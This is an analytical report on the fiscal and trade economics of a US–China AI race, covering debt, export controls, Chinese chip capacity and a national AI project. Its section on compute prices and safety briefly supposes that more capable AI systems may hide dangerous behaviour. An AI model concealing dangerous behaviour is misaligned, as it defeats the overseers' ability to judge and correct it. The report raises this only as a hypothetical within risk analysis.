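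In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Can AI Help the U.S. 'Grow' Its Way Out of Debt?*, Rebecca Patterson calculated that economic growth would have to roughly double, to 4 percent a year for a decade, to keep federal debt from rising relative to GDP. When debt is about 100 percent of GDP, growth has to equal the interest rate plus the primary deficit. The interest rate is about 1.4 percent after inflation, and the primary deficit is 2.6 percent of GDP. Patterson's guest, Natasha Sarin of the Yale Budget Lab, said that only very optimistic technologists forecast growth that fast. Economists' moderate forecast is that productivity will grow by 2.5 percent a year, up from about 1.8 percent over the past decade.

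Bessent has also argued that bond yields rose in 2026 because investors expect more growth, according to Axios' *What higher interest rates are telling us* (2026). If so, growth will improve the debt ratio less than he hopes, because the gap between growth and the interest rate stays the same when both rise by half a point. The ratio then improves mainly if tax revenue grows faster than spending.

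In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) estimate that adding half a percentage point to annual productivity growth for 30 years would lower federal debt in 2056 from 175 to 136 percent of GDP, assuming that interest rates rise by about as much. Of that 39-point reduction, 30 points come from non-interest spending growing more slowly than the economy, and only 2 from higher revenue. Spending grows more slowly partly because the law links retired people's pensions to prices rather than wages.

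But the improvement also depends on Congress letting budgets for defence, transport and education shrink relative to the economy. Dynan and colleagues doubt that it would, because defence spending has shown no trend relative to GDP for three decades. An arms race would make a decline even less likely. The Congressional Budget Office projects that defence spending will fall from 2.8 percent of GDP in 2026 to 2.4 percent in 2036. If it stayed at 2.8 percent, debt in 2036 would be higher by about 2 percent of GDP.

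The benefit to the budget also depends on who receives the extra income. *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy* compares four possibilities.

| Who gets the extra income | Extra productivity growth (points a year) | Fall in debt after 30 years (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, in proportion to current income | 0.5 | 39 |
| The richest fifth | 0.5 | 49 |
| The richest fifth, and many workers lose their jobs | 0.5 | 49 |
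| Owners of capital, and many more workers lose their jobs | 1.0 | 49 |

The budget gains more when the money goes to the richest fifth, because they pay higher tax rates. But the government taxes income from capital at a rate more than 40 percent lower than income in general, which is why twice as much extra growth brings no additional benefit in the last row. Kenneth Rogoff, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), expects AI to shift income towards capital. He argues in *Will AI pay off the West's debts?* that capital is hard to tax because its owners are politically powerful and can move it abroad.

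Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash model a larger boom over a shorter period. A once-in-a-generation rise in productivity would cut the annual deficit from about 6 percent of GDP to 2 percent, an improvement of $2.2 trillion in 2036. But side effects specific to AI would cancel half to two-thirds of that improvement, according to Pringle's *Elon Musk says AI is the only way* (2026). In their more disruptive scenarios, 6 million fewer people work, and 3 million more are of retirement age because of better medicine. More income goes to lightly taxed capital, and higher interest rates add about $60 billion to the cost of the debt.

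AI's effects on jobs and the tax system matter far more to the budget than the direct military cost of racing. The arms race costs $350 billion, an average of $35 billion a year, while the side effects together cost at least $1.1 trillion in 2036.

The costs are also likely to come before the gains. Moody's analysts warned against treating AI as an "immediate fiscal windfall", because governments have to pay for infrastructure before productivity rises. The evidence so far supports this warning. American output per hour grew by about 2.5 percent in the year to early 2026, but the San Francisco Fed's adjusted measure of productivity grew by only 0.07 percent, according to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*.

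All these forecasts concern AI as a whole, and much of the growth they predict would come without a race. To pay for itself, the race has to produce growth that wouldn't otherwise have happened. If the government collects 18 cents in tax from each extra dollar of GDP, a race that costs 1 percent of GDP a year has to make GDP about 5.6 percent higher. Dynan and colleagues' extra half point of productivity growth would take more than ten years to raise GDP that much. A race that cost 0.1 percent of GDP a year would need to raise GDP by only about 0.6 percent, which is much more plausible.

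### Does debt weaken a great power?

*Ferguson's Law* (2025) argues that a great power risks losing its status if it spends more on interest on its debt than on its military. A government must pay interest every year, but it can cut the defence budget, so growing debt tends to reduce military spending. The United States crossed this line in 2024, when it spent 3.1 percent of GDP on interest and 3.0 percent on defence. The Congressional Budget Office expects the gap to widen.

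| | 2026 ($ billion) | 2036 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | 1,039 | 2,144 |
| Defence | 885 | 1,100 |

The historical evidence for this rule is mixed. American interest payments also exceeded defence spending in the 1920s, and the country later became the world's strongest military power. Ferguson acknowledges that a country can cross this threshold because it has won a war and cut its army, and he treats crossing it as a warning sign rather than proof of decline.

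Ferguson's rule is also a poor guide to whether the United States can afford to race. The military requested $1.45 trillion in total for 2027, and interest payments that year are projected to be $1.1 trillion. If the military received and spent the whole amount in one year, the United States would again satisfy the rule by spending more on defense than on interest. But if the government borrowed the extra money, its debt problem would be worse.

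Spending too little on defence might also make borrowing more expensive. Pflueger and Yared (2025), in *Global Hegemony and Exorbitant Privilege*, show that leading military powers have usually borrowed at lower interest rates than their rivals. Britain began to borrow more cheaply than the Netherlands around 1800, and the United States began to borrow more cheaply than Britain around the time of the two world wars. Since 1980, the American borrowing advantage over other rich countries has also tended to grow when international tension rises.

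Their explanation is that investors want bonds that will keep their value in a war, so they prefer to lend to the country they expect to win. That country can then borrow cheaply, spend more on its military and become even more likely to win. But in their model, when countries can borrow very large amounts and investors start to expect the rival to win, that expectation can come true without a war, because the rival can then borrow more cheaply and outspend the leader.

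On this view, part of the spending on a race might pay for itself. If the United States lost its military lead and its interest rates rose by half a point as a result, the government would eventually pay about $160 billion more a year on its current debt, which is more than the whole 2027 request for AI and autonomous systems. However, the model depends on relative military strength, so if China matches every American increase, neither country becomes a safer borrower and both have more debt. The historical evidence comes from navies and armies, and nobody knows how much investors would value a lead in AI. The leading military powers also had the main financial centres of their time, which could explain some of their cheaper borrowing.

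### What earlier rivalries paid back

Public spending on a race can also lead to useful technology. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) studied industries in rich countries and companies in France. Governments may choose to fund industries that are already growing, so they used changes in defence research to separate the effect of public money from that growth. They found that when government-funded research in an industry or company rose by 10 percent, private research rose by 5 to 6 percent, and productivity increased too.

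Moretti and colleagues found that public research funding increases private research spending in the same industry rather than crowding it out. If a government funds $10 billion of research in an industry and companies fund $20 billion, another $1 billion from the government leads companies to add about $1 billion to $1.2 billion of their own. But only $2.2 billion of the $58.5 billion AI request is for research on AI methods, and the study is little help in estimating what the country would get from $46 billion of military infrastructure. The study also found that public research in one country raised private research in the same industry abroad, so some of the benefit may go to competitors.

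The space race is a closer comparison, because the United States paid for it largely to beat the Soviet Union. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) used that rivalry to identify research spending that industries received for political reasons. NASA contractors' research raised output, employment and investment in space-related manufacturing, but the wider economic effects were modest. Kantor said the geopolitical benefits were real but the economic ones were much narrower than people often assume (Florida State University, 2026).

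AI could benefit the civilian economy more than rockets did because companies in almost every industry can use it, but companies are already developing it for those industries with their own money. The parts of the race that the government pays for, such as secure military data centres, may have the fewest civilian uses.

Military spending also supports demand. The IMF estimates that each dollar of it adds about a dollar to GDP, according to The Star's *A wartime economy set to be different this time*. That estimate covers the whole period since the Second World War, and the effect could be smaller now because chips and builders are scarce.

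The trade-off in *The Economics of War* between new military technology and displaced civilian investment comes down to one formula. With the model's standard settings, long-run growth depends on m, the share of GDP that goes to the military:

growth = −0.05 + 0.06 × (1 − m) × (1 + 5m − 60m²)

The first term is the loss from equipment wearing out. The factor (1 − m) is the share of output left for civilian use. The last factor represents technology, which at first improves as military research grows but then suffers from secrecy and wasted talent.

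| Military spending (% of GDP) | Long-run growth (% a year) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.3 |
| 6.5 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 0.6 |

In the paper's model, growth is highest when military spending is 3.2 percent of GDP. The whole 2027 defence request is about 4.4 percent, which seems to be too much. But with another set of numbers in the paper, meant to represent the United States, the peak moves to about 4.8 percent, and the same request looks slightly too small. Neither set comes from data on how military spending affects growth, so Congress can't use the model to find the limit.

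### Taxes or borrowing?

The federal government already runs a large deficit, so a new AI programme adds to the debt unless Congress raises taxes or cuts something else. Borrowing makes sense for a large, temporary cost because a tax increase big enough to pay for it at once would do more damage than smaller taxes spread over many years. Governments have long borrowed to fight wars for this reason. Ferguson distinguishes such emergencies from normal years, when a prudent government balances its budget or runs a surplus.

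The tax needed to pay for the race therefore depends heavily on how long it lasts. If the race costs 1 percent of GDP a year for five years and the government borrows the money, its debt rises by about 5 percent of GDP. With the interest rate half a percentage point above the economy's growth rate, a tax of 0.025 percent of GDP, or about $8 billion a year, would keep the added debt from growing relative to the economy. If the race never ends, the government eventually needs a tax of 1 percent of GDP, or about $320 billion a year, plus more for the debt it built up before imposing the tax.

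An AI race looks more like the permanent case, because it has no agreed end and chips need replacing within years. Taxes are therefore the better way to pay for most of it, especially in peacetime. In the earlier example, the government borrowed to race, and debt reached 136 percent of GDP after ten years. If taxes had covered the extra spending, debt would have reached 125 percent, or lower if interest rates had also risen less.

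The choice of tax also affects the race. A tax on data centres or AI profits would fall on the companies that benefit most, but they might build less or move abroad, as Rogoff's argument suggests. A tax on consumption wouldn't directly discourage building, and it would reduce other demand for scarce workers and materials. It would take a larger share of income from poorer families than from richer ones, though Dynan and colleagues suggest exempting moderate amounts of spending.

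They also suggest that the government could buy shares in companies, for a public investment fund or for citizens' individual accounts. The public would receive part of the profits if AI succeeded. But a government that borrowed to buy the shares would still owe the money if AI disappointed.

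## China's state-led investment and the trade in chips

China pays for AI with state funds, bank loans, local government money and company profits, though officials have announced much more spending than they have paid out so far. Because China has weak consumer demand and plenty of savings, this spending probably raises prices and interest rates less than American spending does. Chips are the exception, because US restrictions on sales to China and, more recently, China's own import restrictions have made them scarce there.

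### Announced money and spent money

In 2025 China set up a national venture capital guidance fund, which invests public money in favoured industries in the hope that other investors will join in. Newspapers often describe it as a fund of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion), but that figure is a target, and most of the money is meant to come from the other investors. According to Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025), these are meant to include local governments, state-owned companies, banks and private firms.

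| What the figure measures | Billion yuan | Billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Total that officials hope to raise over 20 years | 1,000 | 140 |
| Size of the three regional funds set up so far | More than 150 | 21 |
| Money from the central government | 100 | 14 |
| Yearly average if the fund reaches its target | 50 | 7 |

Caixin Global's *China Launches $14 Billion State Fund to Back Strategic Tech Industries* (2025) gives the central government's contribution, China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025) gives the size of the regional funds, and IFR's *China to Invest 1 Trillion Yuan in Robotics and High-Tech Industries* (2025) gives the 20-year period. None of these figures shows how much start-ups have received.

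Even if the fund reaches its target, its $7 billion a year will equal about 1 percent of what Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend in 2026, and some of it will go to biotechnology and robots. The fund also can't build data centres, because each investment is limited to 50 million yuan, or $7 million, as Particle.news' *China Launches Three Hard-Tech VC Funds Under New National Guidance Program* reports. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia cost $6.4 billion, about 900 times that limit.

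Local governments have announced large sums too. The city of Beijing wants new technology funds to exceed 1 trillion yuan by the end of 2027 and outstanding technology loans to reach 5.5 trillion, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing to Channel Trillions of Yuan into Sci-Tech Innovation* (2025). Adding these figures to the national fund could count some money twice, because any yuan the city invests in a regional fund may count towards both targets. The loan figure also covers all kinds of technology and includes loans that banks made years ago.

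A loan is worth much less to the borrower than its face value. Suppose a state bank lends an AI company 10 billion yuan at 2 percent when a private lender would have charged 4 percent. The bank reports 10 billion yuan of support for technology, but the company saves only 200 million yuan a year in interest.

Company spending probably matters more than any of this for data centres, but it is hard to measure. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026), Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi point out that the biggest tenant of Chinese data centres doesn't file American-style annual accounts and that several big landlords have never listed their shares. Published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. They mapped more than 1,000 sites and estimate the capacity at just over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States. Many of these sites are used for ordinary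 computing, so the totals are a poor measure of AI capacity.

China's other form of support is electricity. Yew and Wen (2026) describe its huge power-building programme as its one advantage over the United States in AI. Low prices are only a small part of that advantage. Horinger's servers use about 170 megawatts. If each kilowatt-hour cost 3 cents less than in America (an invented figure), Huawei would save about $45 million a year, or 0.7 percent of what the site cost to build. Having power available immediately is worth more than low prices. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a one-year delay in opening costs the owner of an American data centre more than doubling its electricity price would.

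### Why the same spending has different effects on prices

Chinese consumer demand has been weak since the property market slumped in 2021, leaving many builders and factories with spare capacity. The example below compares two economies that can each produce 1,000 units a year. Each starts an AI programme that uses 30 units.

| | Busy economy | Slack economy |
|---|---|---|
| What it can produce | 1,000 | 1,000 |
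| Demand before the programme | 1,000 | 950 |
| Demand after the programme | 1,030 | 980 |
| Shortfall | 30 | None |

In the busy economy, prices or interest rates rise until the programme has crowded out 30 units of other spending, unless imports fill the gap. In the slack economy, it crowds out no other spending. In 2026, the United States was closer to the busy economy and China to the slack one.

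China saves more than 40 percent of its national income, over twice the American share, and its capital controls make it hard for households to invest abroad. Banks therefore have plenty of deposits to lend, and a new borrower can attract money without offering much more interest.

The spending still has a cost. Households earn little on their deposits, and if a state bank lends to a data centre that nobody uses, the loss eventually falls on savers or taxpayers. Reports of empty Chinese data centres are common, though Everlyn and colleagues call it a lazy assumption that China's capacity is empty. Investment also adds to what the economy can produce, so if household demand doesn't grow as well, companies have to cut prices or sell abroad. Many Chinese AI companies have done both.

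China's economy has spare capacity, such as idle construction workers, but it can't quickly make more advanced chips or the memory inside them. Extra Chinese demand for these therefore raises their price, even while house prices fall.

### Cheap models and American profits

Chinese policy puts more weight on using AI widely than on having the best model, as the State Council's adoption targets show. Ngai and Leung (2026), in *China isn't trying to beat the U.S. at AI*, describe this as a different game from the American one. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* makes a similar argument, reporting that the Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year were within a few percent of the best American ones but cost about a tenth as much, and that Chinese companies were widely deploying "good enough" AI.

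Many of these models are open-weight, so companies can use them without paying the developer. The best known come from DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou whose R1 model surprised American investors in January 2025.

Dean Baker, an American economist who warned about the housing bubble of the 2000s, thinks these prices are a serious problem for American AI companies. He admits that he is no expert on the technology, but his argument depends mainly on arithmetic. His *A Quick Note on the AI Bubble* cites a Financial Times report that Chinese companies charge $2 to $3 per million output tokens (fragments of words that a model produces), while American companies charge $15. According to the same report, Chinese companies have overtaken American ones in the number of tokens sold. In another column, Baker cites a report that M2, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, performs about as well as the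 best American models at 8 percent of the cost.

Suppose an American company charges $15 per million tokens and spends $4 running the model, leaving $11 for research and data centres. If Chinese competition forces its price down to $5, it has $1 left and must sell 11 times as many tokens to earn the same amount. Investors who valued the company on the old price would have paid far too much. In *Chinese AI Seems to be Leaping Ahead* (2025), Baker says it would be ironic if the success of Chinese AI burst the American bubble.

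Selling more tokens does not necessarily bring in more revenue. If Chinese companies sold 60 percent of all tokens at $2.50 per million and American companies sold 40 percent at $15, the American companies would take 80 percent of the revenue.

Many customers also have good reason to pay for the best model. Suppose a programming task uses 2 million tokens, which cost $30 from an American company and $5 from a Chinese one. A programmer costs $100 an hour, so the better model is worth the extra $25 if it saves more than 15 minutes of the programmer's time. For sorting customer emails, the cheaper model is probably good enough. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model loses half its share of revenue within 12 weeks, which suggests that many buyers want the newest model, but also means that no company can charge a high price for long.

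Cloud revenue supports the reply to Baker so far. It grew quickly at Google and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026, long after Chinese models became cheap, and Microsoft still couldn't meet demand. But a company that rents out chips is safer than one that only sells a model, because a customer who switches to a free model such as DeepSeek on an American cloud still pays the owner of the data centre. Baker's argument is therefore stronger against developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic than against the companies that build most of the data centres.

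The low prices also depend partly on American research. Chinese developers have trained models on the outputs of better American ones, a method called distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI began to police it much more strictly in September 2026, according to reporting by The Information relayed in Michael Parekh's newsletter *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026). Researchers at DeepSeek estimated in October that if distillation stopped altogether, the American lead could grow to nine months, up from three to six. A longer lead would let American companies keep their prices high for longer.

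### What American export controls restrict

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the rules have changed often. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes a long-term tightening "in fits and starts". In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and formally repealed most of it in November 2026.

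In January 2026 the US government loosened its limits on selling Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip, to China. It let companies apply for licences to sell the chip and imposed a 25 percent tariff on eligible chips that passed through the United States on their way to China. It approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

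Chinese companies also rented many chips in other countries, which the rules mostly allowed. ServerNews (2026), a Russian technology site citing the South China Morning Post, reports that China can remotely use foreign computing power equivalent to 1 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, with a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027. By comparison, Huawei's total sales of its main AI chip, the 910C, were equivalent to about 690,000 H100s by March 2026.

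A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around the limits on shipping chips, according to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides companies headquartered in China with computing equivalent to roughly 760 H100s or more. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence.

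The forecast of 2.8 million predates this rule, so it is now probably much too high. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer that got most of its Nvidia computing from abroad, has already cancelled a planned $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia, according to Parekh.

Closing the loophole has a drawback for Washington. If relations get worse, it can cut off a Chinese company that rents American chips in Malaysia, but it can't take back a chip that is already in Shanghai. Renting also earns money for American chipmakers. But the Chinese company permanently keeps any model it trains on rented chips, and that matters more to a government that wants to slow Chinese AI.

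### What the controls cost American companies

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the three months to 25 October 2026. In November, its interim chief executive said that it had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume. At that quarterly rate, sales would have come to almost $10 billion a year, and the tariff, if applied to their full value, would have raised about $2.4 billion a year for the American government.

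Earlier limits had similar costs. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia's sales of the H20, a weaker chip it designed for China, fell by $4 billion in one quarter of 2025, and that Nvidia sold none in China.

These figures overstate the loss, because Nvidia can sell some of the chips to other customers. It sold about $650 million of H20s outside China in the same quarter. While chips are scarce, factories can also use capacity no longer needed for Chinese orders to make chips for American companies. The loss would be greater if the AI boom ended and Nvidia had more chips than it could sell.

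Beijing is also responsible for some of the lost sales. AsiaOne reports that it has restricted imports of the H200 to reduce China's dependence on American technology. In November 2026, about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. An H200 has roughly the same raw computing power as an H100, so those chips could do the work of seven data centres like Horinger.

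Chinese companies wanted the chips and had American permission to buy them, and several had each obtained about 10,000. A government that did not fear depending on a rival would have little reason to keep the rest out, so the lost trade is a clear economic harm of the rivalry.

### Smuggling and substitution

Export controls make chips more expensive in China than elsewhere, which rewards smuggling. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 in Singapore and $45,000 in Shenzhen. A smuggler who expects to lose one chip in five still makes a profit, because five chips cost $150,000 and the four that arrive sell for $180,000. Stricter enforcement raises the risk, but it also makes the chips scarcer and pushes up the Chinese price.

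Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said Nvidia itself had complied with the controls. Parekh writes that an American crackdown about a year earlier had already made smuggling harder, which led more Chinese companies to rent chips abroad instead.

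China's other response to the export controls is to make chips at home. It was already subsidising its chip industry in 2014, before the controls, but the controls gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

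Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, which China has only begun to make. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. By then, however, Nvidia will get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte as Huawei. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as it got from Chinese factories in 2028, it would produce only 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

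CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* uses this gap to argue for keeping the export controls. If the United States exported 3 million H200s in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce on its own before 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Opponents reply that the controls protect Huawei from its strongest competitor. The Huawei executive quoted by Geopolitechs claimed in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the controls.

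The evidence favours CFR's view for the next few years. If Chinese chips were already good enough, Chinese companies would not have needed to rent a million H100s' worth of computing abroad. The controls may look worse in the 2030s if Huawei has used its protected market to build chips it can sell worldwide. But Beijing's import limits also give Huawei much of that protection, so lifting the American controls would no longer be enough to prevent this.

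### Horinger and Colossus 2

Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Cottier and Bye estimate that it has about 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Huawei doesn't publish the number of chips at Horinger, but satellite images allow an estimate. The number of cooling units on each building gives an estimate of how much heat they can remove, and so how much power the computers inside could use. Huawei's chip sales then suggest which chips fill the buildings, assuming four months between sale and use. This gives about 105,000 of the 910C chips and 8,000 older ones in the three buildings already running, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The true figure could plausibly be from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, or roughly 3 to 12 percent of Colossus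 2.

Comparing one site in each country exaggerates the difference between the countries if one of them spreads its chips more widely. Horinger had taken only 11 percent of the 910Cs Huawei had sold, and Cottier and Bye found two other Chinese sites that may be slightly bigger. The comparison still shows that chips are a much bigger problem for China than buildings and electricity, since China's total data-centre capacity, measured in power, is 43 percent of America's.

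Epoch AI projects that Horinger will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, at a total cost of $13.3 billion. Even then, it would be about an eighth of Colossus 2's current size.

### China's own export controls

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed limits on exports of 23 AI technologies, as part of a draft list of 40 technologies that also covers solar power and biomedicine. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban some exports completely, including the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve national defence. Other technologies on the list would need an export licence.

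The draft would do little to stop Chinese companies from selling AI abroad. It exempts technology that is already public and access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Open-source exports would get simpler licensing. A German company could therefore keep paying for a Chinese chatbot or running a published model, but a Chinese developer might need permission to install a restricted model on a computer in Germany. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register certain transfers in advance.

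Officials describe the revision as routine and not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The commerce ministry also said it wants to stop the misuse of AI that can write malicious software, a reason unrelated to rivalry. But AsiaOne also reports that Chinese officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and others about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. If they did this, American developers would face less competition on price, and Chinese companies would lose foreign customers who help pay for their research. Beijing would then bear the same kind of cost as Washington does when Nvidia loses Chinese sales.

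### Does more expensive compute make racers safer?

Export controls make compute more expensive for Chinese developers, while subsidies make it cheaper. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines how the price of compute affects the risk of a disaster. In its model, each racer buys compute and divides it between its AI's performance and safety. As in Tullock's contest, a racer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. If anyone causes a disaster, nobody gets the prize and every racer suffers a loss.

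For P units of compute spent on performance and S units spent on safety,

performance = B × P^β

safety = A × S^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the racer is. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute. The most important number is θ, which measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it gets more powerful. Safety is expressed as odds, so a value of 4 means a 4 in 5 chance that the racer doesn't cause a disaster.

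When compute gets more expensive, racers buy less of it for both safety and performance. Spending less on safety makes a disaster more likely, but a weaker system is easier to make safe. Jensen and colleagues find that, for identical racers, a higher price makes the world safer only if θ is greater than α/β.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1. A racer starts with safety of 4, and a higher price makes it halve both kinds of spending.

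| θ | Safety after the price rise | Chance of causing no disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 77%, down from 80% |
| 1 | 4.0 | 80%, unchanged |
| 2 | 5.7 | 85%, up from 80% |

Nobody knows the value of θ for advanced AI. It could be low or even negative for products that nobody will buy unless they are safe, such as self-driving cars, an example from Jensen and colleagues. If more capable systems are better at hiding dangerous behaviour, θ could be high. A tax on compute in both countries might therefore increase or reduce the danger.

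Export controls and subsidies change the price of compute for only one side, which makes the result harder to predict. If compute becomes cheap enough for one racer, its competitors can no longer keep up and it can spend heavily on safety, so the chance of a disaster falls towards zero. But a smaller subsidy can make a disaster more likely, because the racers are still close enough to compete and the cheaper compute goes partly into performance. When θ is high, giving no subsidy is safer than giving a moderate one to either side.

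If only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, cheaper compute does more good for a racer that thinks safety is very difficult than for a competitor that thinks it is easy. This holds only when their beliefs are far apart. If one racer is just somewhat more cautious, cheaper compute for that racer can do more harm than cheaper compute for its competitor.

In this model, the strongest argument for American export controls is that they leave Chinese developers too far behind to put pressure on American ones. A lead of three to six months is probably too short for that. Controls that slow a competitor a little could still help if θ is high, since the competitor would build less powerful systems. But the model holds the price of each racer's compute fixed, whereas Beijing has responded to the controls by supporting Huawei, which may eventually make Chinese compute cheap again.

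Jensen and colleagues also assume that the prize is the same size however good the winning system is. If a government or company wants more powerful AI for its own sake, it may keep spending on performance even after its competitors have dropped out, and a large lead would do less to improve safety. Jensen and colleagues tested most of their results by solving the model for many sets of numbers instead of proving them in general, so there could be exceptions.

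## A national AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project

A national project is a government-led effort that pools a country's AI resources under one programme. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made such a project its top recommendation to Congress, comparing it to the Manhattan Project. American companies have since spent so much on AI that spending the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project did would add little. A national project would now matter mainly because a government can combine the companies' chips and have its own orders filled first. Much of the cost would fall on other customers, so it would not appear in the federal budget.

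### Epoch AI's calculation

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) calculated for Epoch AI how large a model a national AI project could train by the end of 2027. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of American GDP in its peak year, and the same share today would be about $122 billion. NASA's budget at the height of the Apollo Moon programme was 0.8 percent of GDP, or about $244 billion today. Berg and Ho assume that the government spends at about these rates and also takes control of companies' existing compute.

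Their main calculation uses the Apollo figure and Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second for each dollar it costs.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Spend $244 billion a year for three years | $732 billion |
| Allow for chips that give 30% better value each year | Equivalent to $974 billion of 2025 chips |
| Subtract 20% for costs other than hardware | $779 billion |
| Multiply by the H100's speed per dollar | 1.7 × 10²² operations a second |
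| Run the chips for 100 days | 1.5 × 10²⁹ operations |
| Assume they reach 40% of their top speed | 5.9 × 10²⁸ operations |
| Double the speed by using less precise arithmetic | 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations |

Berg and Ho made a second estimate by extrapolating Nvidia's sales. It gives the project the equivalent of 27 million H100s and a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ lies between their two estimates and is close to what 27 million H100s would achieve under the assumptions in the table. That is about 10,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4, and Berg and Ho think a training run of that size would come two years ahead of schedule.

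Berg and Ho estimate that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. This is probably too low, because it is only 274 watts per chip. *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, projects 550 watts for each H100 equivalent in 2027, so 27 million of them would need about 15 gigawatts. Berg and Ho seem to have assumed that a chip running at 40 percent of its theoretical top speed uses 40 percent of its full power, but a chip running below top speed can still use most of its full power.

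The difference matters because Berg and Ho planned to use some of the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity due in 2027, which would cover 7.4 gigawatts but not 15. The project could afford more power stations, since even twice the roughly $8 billion that Berg and Ho estimated for them would be small beside $244 billion a year. But plants of more than 3 gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build. The project could avoid this delay by spreading the training over many sites, though that is technically harder.

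### The money is already there

Since Berg and Ho wrote, private spending on AI has overtaken spending on both historical projects. The last two rows of the table below use Juniewicz's estimate for American AI data centres and Wachter and Wachter's forecast for the five largest investors.

| | $ billion a year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 122 | 0.4% |
| NASA during Apollo, peak year | 244 | 0.8% |
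| AI data centres in the United States, early 2026 | 250 | 0.8% |
| Five largest investors worldwide, 2026 | 755 | 2.4% |

The gap between AI investment and the Manhattan Project, as shares of GDP, may widen. *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History* (Tooze, 2026) quotes a news report giving the economist Stijn van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that investment in data centres and related AI infrastructure will average 3.6 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. That average is nine times the Manhattan Project's peak share.

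The companies' money goes a long way in Berg and Ho's formula too. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026, of which perhaps 70 percent, or $511 billion, is in the United States. Three years at that rate would buy a training run of 2.5 × 10²⁹ operations, which is more than the headline figure. But the companies would have to run all their chips as one machine. If they split the chips equally, each could manage only about 6 × 10²⁸. (This overstates what they could do, since some of their spending goes on ordinary cloud computing.)

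A government could therefore contribute by pooling compute. Berg and Ho estimate that this would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, even if nobody built anything new, and bring progress forward by about a year. Dean's projections imply a similar multiple, because the leading company has about a fifth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2027 and American data centres use about five-sixths of the world's AI power. The physical task would be enormous, however, because the project would need to link about 23 sites the size of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, which has the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s.

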